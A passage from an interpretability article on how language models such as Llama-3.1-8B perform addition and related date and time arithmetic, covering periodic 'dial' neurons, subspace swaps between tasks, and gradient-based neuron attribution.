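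When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the graph showed no such step.

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This supports the role they gave the feature, but it doesn't show which neurons perform the addition.

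### The same neurons for sums, hours and months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that do addition. They also studied how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

A probe shows that the model's activations at the token for the starting month arrange the months in a circle, so the model might add six by moving six steps around it. But the probe couldn't reliably detect such a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22–25, and the model had already combined the month with the number by layer 18.

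Feucht and colleagues located this step by learning which small subspaces of the residual stream could be swapped between prompts. For example, moving the contents of the starting month's subspace from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". These swaps worked almost every time just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after it, their success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and swaps of the answer itself began to work.

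They then swapped the answer part between different tasks. When they inserted the part from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they inserted the part from "six months after August" into a sum, the model produced 14 or 114. Swaps from months to sums gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. So the model first works out 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into a month. The extra 100 fits the dial account, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every dial whose period divides 100.

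The conversion is the weak point. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered every month question with a sum of at most 12, but only 55% of those with a higher sum. Even on questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, swapping the answer part into an addition problem gave the correct total 63% of the time.

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues compared each layer-18 neuron's output weights with the answer subspace. They chose a cut-off by eye and kept the 28 neurons, out of 14,336, that matched most closely for addition. All the neurons that passed the same cut-off for hours, months and weekdays were among these 28, except one for hours.

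| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition, 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |
| hours, up to 24 later | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| months, up to 12 later | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| weekdays, up to 7 later | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the MLP block's contribution to these tasks in this layer. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other layers must contribute too.

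Each neuron's average activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period work together, and their outputs add up to a vector whose direction gives the sum's position within that period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Zeroing just these two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours. Our example network also distinguishes odd sums from even ones, since a sum is odd when exactly one of its two numbers is odd.

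The neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums. On the hours task, in 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the number of hours to add. But on plain addition, both sums depend on both numbers, so the multiplication step isn't fully explained. GPT-J's neurons don't multiply in this way.

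Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the dial positions on plain sums, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers to questions about hours, months and weekdays. This worked on average, which is good evidence that the tasks share a code. But they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, and the method mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

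### Finding the neurons with gradients

Feucht and colleagues needed a separate search for each task to find these neurons. Shilov and colleagues tested whether they could find the same neurons with the low-compute attribution score used in their community search. For each task, they averaged each neuron's score over 256 prompts and listed the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18.

| Task | Neurons identified by Feucht and colleagues | Number among the top 40 | Share |
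|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

Forty neurons drawn at random would usually include none of the 28, so the agreement is impressive. But the two studies aren't fully independent, because three researchers worked on both and the later study reused prompts from the earlier one.

For addition, the top 40 also include 23 neurons that aren't among the 28. The gradient scores may overstate their importance, or the list of 28 may be incomplete. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their list is missing some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 causes errors mainly when both numbers are large. Zeroing the other 23 neurons and checking large sums would help show which explanation is right.

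### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the same kind of plot in different ways. Suppose a neuron's activation is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. It is 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, 0.31 when it ends in 3 or 7, and negative otherwise. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as a wave with period 10. Nikankin and colleagues, who look at the prompts with the strongest activations, might give it the rule "the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6". Similarly, a wave with a long period would look like a rule about a range of numbers. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble periodic components, one with a long period and one with period 10.

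The explanations conflict if the bag of heuristics means that neurons directly promote particular answers, because that doesn't explain why the model computes 14 on the way to "February". The swaps between tasks are strong evidence that Llama-3.1-8B represents the sum before it chooses an answer. But neurons that follow simple rules could help build that sum, and Nikankin and colleagues allow for neurons that only pass information on.

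The studies also disagree about which components compute the answer. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* attributes the answer's rough size mainly to MLP blocks, and properties such as whether it is odd or even mainly to attention. In GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, MLP neurons seem to compute both. Differences between the models may explain the disagreement, since the earlier paper's main analysis used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on arithmetic.

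One experiment could compare waves and rules directly. We would keep only the 28 neurons in layer 18's MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B, which gives 86.4% accuracy on addition, and then replace each neuron's activation with a prediction. One version would predict the activation from waves in the two numbers and their sum. The other would use rules about ranges and last digits, predicting one value when a rule applies and another when it doesn't. We would fit both versions to half of the 10,000 sums, with the same number of adjustable values, and test them on the other half.

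If both versions kept accuracy near 86%, the waves and rules would be two descriptions of the same mechanism. If only the wave version did, the model would depend on differences in activation that the rules discard. If only the rule version did, the smooth waves would be an idealisation of a mechanism closer to a lookup table. Kantamneni and Tegmark's test of fitted waves in GPT-J is close to the wave half of this experiment, but the rules still need an equivalent test.
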